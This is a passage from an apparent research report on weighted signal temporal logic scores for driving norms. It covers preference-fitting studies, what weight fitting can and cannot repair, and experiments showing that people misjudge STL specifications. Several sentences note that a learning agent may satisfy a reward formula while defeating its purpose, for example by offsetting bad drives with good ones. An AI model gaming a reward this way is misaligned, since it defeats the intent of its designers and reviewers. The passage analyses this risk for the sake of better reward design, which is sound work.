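The 2024 study asked eight people, aged 25 to 35, to compare simulated drives. In one scenario a car stopped at a stop sign, and in the other it approached a crossing that a pedestrian was using. Each person judged 50 pairs per scenario. The researchers fitted weights for each person on 35 of the pairs, tested them on the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table shows the average accuracy on the test pairs.

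| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient | 72.4% | too slow to run |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

Weighted STL did about as well as the two general-purpose methods at the stop sign and slightly better at the crossing. With eight participants, such small differences are weak evidence. The general-purpose methods also used different inputs, which were the frequencies in each signal and its unweighted robustness. The researchers say that the weights improved on unweighted robustness, but they do not include it in their averages, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

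Every drive in these comparisons kept the traffic rule, so the study tested only whether weights can capture preferences among lawful drives. The fitted weights may not suit drives that break the rule. Suppose someone judges lawful drives mainly by the gap. Plain weights fitted to those judgements would give the gap a small weight, for example 1 against 3 for speed, because a smaller weight makes the gap decide the score more often. Drive P then scores −9 and drive Q −3. Q gets the higher score, although it has the larger gap breach and this person cares most about gaps.

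The study also tested one participant's fitted models on 100 pairs in which one drive obeyed the stop sign and the other did not. Weighted STL ranked the lawful drive higher in every pair, as its design guarantees. The Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, because their training data contained no unlawful drives. After training on 50 pairs of lawful and unlawful drives, their rates rose to 87% and 100%.

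The 2025 study did not collect preferences from people. In one experiment, the researchers generated ten robot routes and made up preferences for five pairs of them. Reversing a single preference led to a different route, so the method does respond to its data. In the other experiment, they fitted weights to the finishing orders of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 Formula 1 races at Monza, then predicted the 2025 order. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. They also tested a version without lap times. The table shows the share of pairs of cars whose order in the 2025 race was predicted correctly.

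| Formula | Cars included | Random search | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | finishers only | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Full | all | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| Without lap times | finishers only | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Without lap times | all | 78.9% | 64.7% |

On the training races, the linear program beat the average random search in all four cases, even though the researchers stopped it after four hours, before it was guaranteed to have found the best weights. On the new race it was clearly ahead in only one case, and random search results there varied by about ten percentage points. Optimising the weights better helps only if the formula includes the factors that matter to people's judgements.

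Neither study fitted weights to people's judgements of violations. The Reasonable Crowd annotations would suit this purpose because nearly all of the annotated drives broke a rule. Collecting new data for each user would be slower. Participants in the 2024 study could find even 50 pairs overwhelming. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a method for selecting questions so that fewer are needed.

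### What fitting can repair

Weights solve the problem of units. If we switch speed from kilometres per hour to metres per second, a weight of 3.6 on the speed margin restores the original score. Weights can also set how much a margin on one norm counts relative to a margin on another, which STL leaves open, and we can fit them to people's choices instead of basing them on sensor ranges.

Weights on moments are more limited, because they belong to fixed positions in the time window. They can make the third second count double, but not whichever second a child is near the road. The score also depends on a single weighted moment, so making duration count requires combining the moments differently, such as by taking a mean.

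A weight only multiplies a margin by a constant, so a designer who wants a curve like the one for theft has to transform the predicate first, for example by replacing an excess of $m$ with $m^{0.27}$. The 2025 method could in principle fit the exponent too, because $\ln(w\,m^p) = \ln w + p \ln m$ is linear in both $\ln w$ and $p$.

Comparisons between drives could determine only the ratio between the exponents of different norms, because raising every weighted margin to the same power would change all the scores but leave every ranking the same. Two scoring functions can therefore predict people's choices equally well but differ on whether ten small breaches are worse than one large one when an agent adds up the scores.

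### What fitting cannot repair

Weights can't move the threshold at which a score changes sign. If a required distance is too large, as it seemed to be for pedestrians on the pavement in the Reasonable Crowd, a smaller weight makes the supposed breach milder but doesn't remove it. Fitting the threshold would fix this, but it would change the rule to match the data.

A missing norm causes a different error. In the Formula 1 results, the formula fitted without lap times ordered 90.2% of pairs correctly in the training races with all cars included, but only 64.7% in the new race. The other weights had made up for the missing condition in the training races, but did not do so in the new one. Fitting cannot account for a missing factor that is not in the signal, such as a driver's intention.

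Some conditions also have no useful margin to weight. A full stop requires a speed of exactly zero, so even a perfect stop has a margin of zero, and it stays zero under any weight. The 2024 study replaced this condition with a signal that is $+\infty$ when the car is stationary and $-\infty$ otherwise. The other margins then determine the scores of lawful drives, but every failure to stop scores $-\infty$. Rolling past the sign at 1 km/h therefore scores the same as passing it at 50 km/h, and no finite weight can change that.

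Even with the right norms, adjusting the weights cannot produce every ranking. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions joined by "and". If each signal is read as a drive's speed and gap margins, the four drives are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings, and none of the seven puts both lopsided drives, the first and the last, ahead of the two more balanced ones.

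Writing the same formula twice and joining the copies with "or" makes all 24 rankings possible. The verdict is unchanged, but each copy has its own weights. Joining the copies with "and" does not help. The judgements a score can be fitted to therefore depend on details of the formula that have no legal meaning. A formula that can produce any ranking can also fit people's mistakes, so the extra freedom is not always an advantage.

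A more radical option is to learn the norms themselves. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer a set of goals and their order from comparisons in which people may also call two outcomes equal or incomparable. In their example, the supervisor of a flower-pollinating robot cares which kinds of flower it visits and in what order. With enough of the right comparisons, the method recovers the supervisor's preferences exactly. But deciding whether a model of a given size fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The model also works with sequences of events and has no margins, so it cannot grade how far a driver exceeded a limit.

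### The cost of a fixed verdict

Because the sign is fixed, a careless or impatient user cannot train the score to rank an unlawful drive above a lawful one. For example, drivers sometimes prefer rolling past a stop sign to stopping. If a preference dataset contains such a choice, no positive weights can reproduce it, and the method fits as many of the other pairs as it can.

Because of the same property, no choice of weights can make the score reflect a judgement that a breach was reasonable. Sun and colleagues' annotators excused the driver who crossed a double yellow line. Suppose the alternative was to wait behind a stopped truck for ten minutes. Waiting keeps the rule, so it scores higher than crossing under any weights. A tiny weight on the rule can make crossing the mildest breach, which helps when every option breaks some norm, but crossing still ranks below every option that breaks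 none.

A designer who wants to excuse the driver has to write an exception into the formula, such as "unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane". The change to the verdict is then explicit, and a lawyer can examine the wording. Learning a separate order of priorities for each scenario, as Chang and colleagues did, is more flexible, but it doesn't produce written exceptions that a lawyer can check. Which is better depends on the norm. Few people would want exceptions to a rule against hitting pedestrians to be learned, but a rule about lane markings often needs exceptions.

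The protection also applies only when we compare single drives. If an agent maximises its average score, positive weights don't stop good drives from offsetting bad ones.

### Can people check the result?

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay argue that fitted weights are interpretable because each one shows how important a condition or moment is. Reading importance from the weights is harder than this suggests, because a large plain weight makes a condition count more in a breach and less in a compliant drive. A person checking the score must also understand the formula the weights belong to.

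Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can work out what STL constraints allow. They showed 62 adults, some of them experts in formal logic, a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with STL constraints on how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win the game, at least one such plan could lose, or no plan could meet the constraints. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions, and earned more for correct answers.

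The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake for a norm, because the reviewer approves a formula that an agent can satisfy while defeating its purpose, like the tram that waits until it is late enough to speed.

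Translating the symbols into indented English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

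More practice with examples did not clearly help. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a similar task with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants who only read the specification scored 62%. Those who had to draw paths supporting their answer before giving it took about twice as long and scored 66%, or 67% if the software checked that the paths met the specification. The differences in accuracy were not significant, though with about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

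Writing formulas is also error-prone. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers use linear temporal logic, STL's simpler predecessor, and found that translating English into a formula was the most common source of errors. People who translate a statute into STL face the same task, with thresholds and time windows added.

These studies tested verdicts, so they do not show how well people understand margins or weights. Participants had to imagine every plan that a specification allowed, which is harder than reading a single speed limit. A reviewer of a reward has to do the same, because a learning agent will search for whatever behaviour scores best. The results do not support the claim that a reward is easy to check because it is written in STL.

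People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to generate trajectories that only just satisfy a specification, so that reviewers can check them for unintended behaviour. For a fitted score, designers could also show people pairs of breaches that the old and new weights rank differently. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that learns the formula itself from a teacher who only labels examples and answers questions in plain language. The method has not yet been tried with human users, whose labels will contain mistakes.
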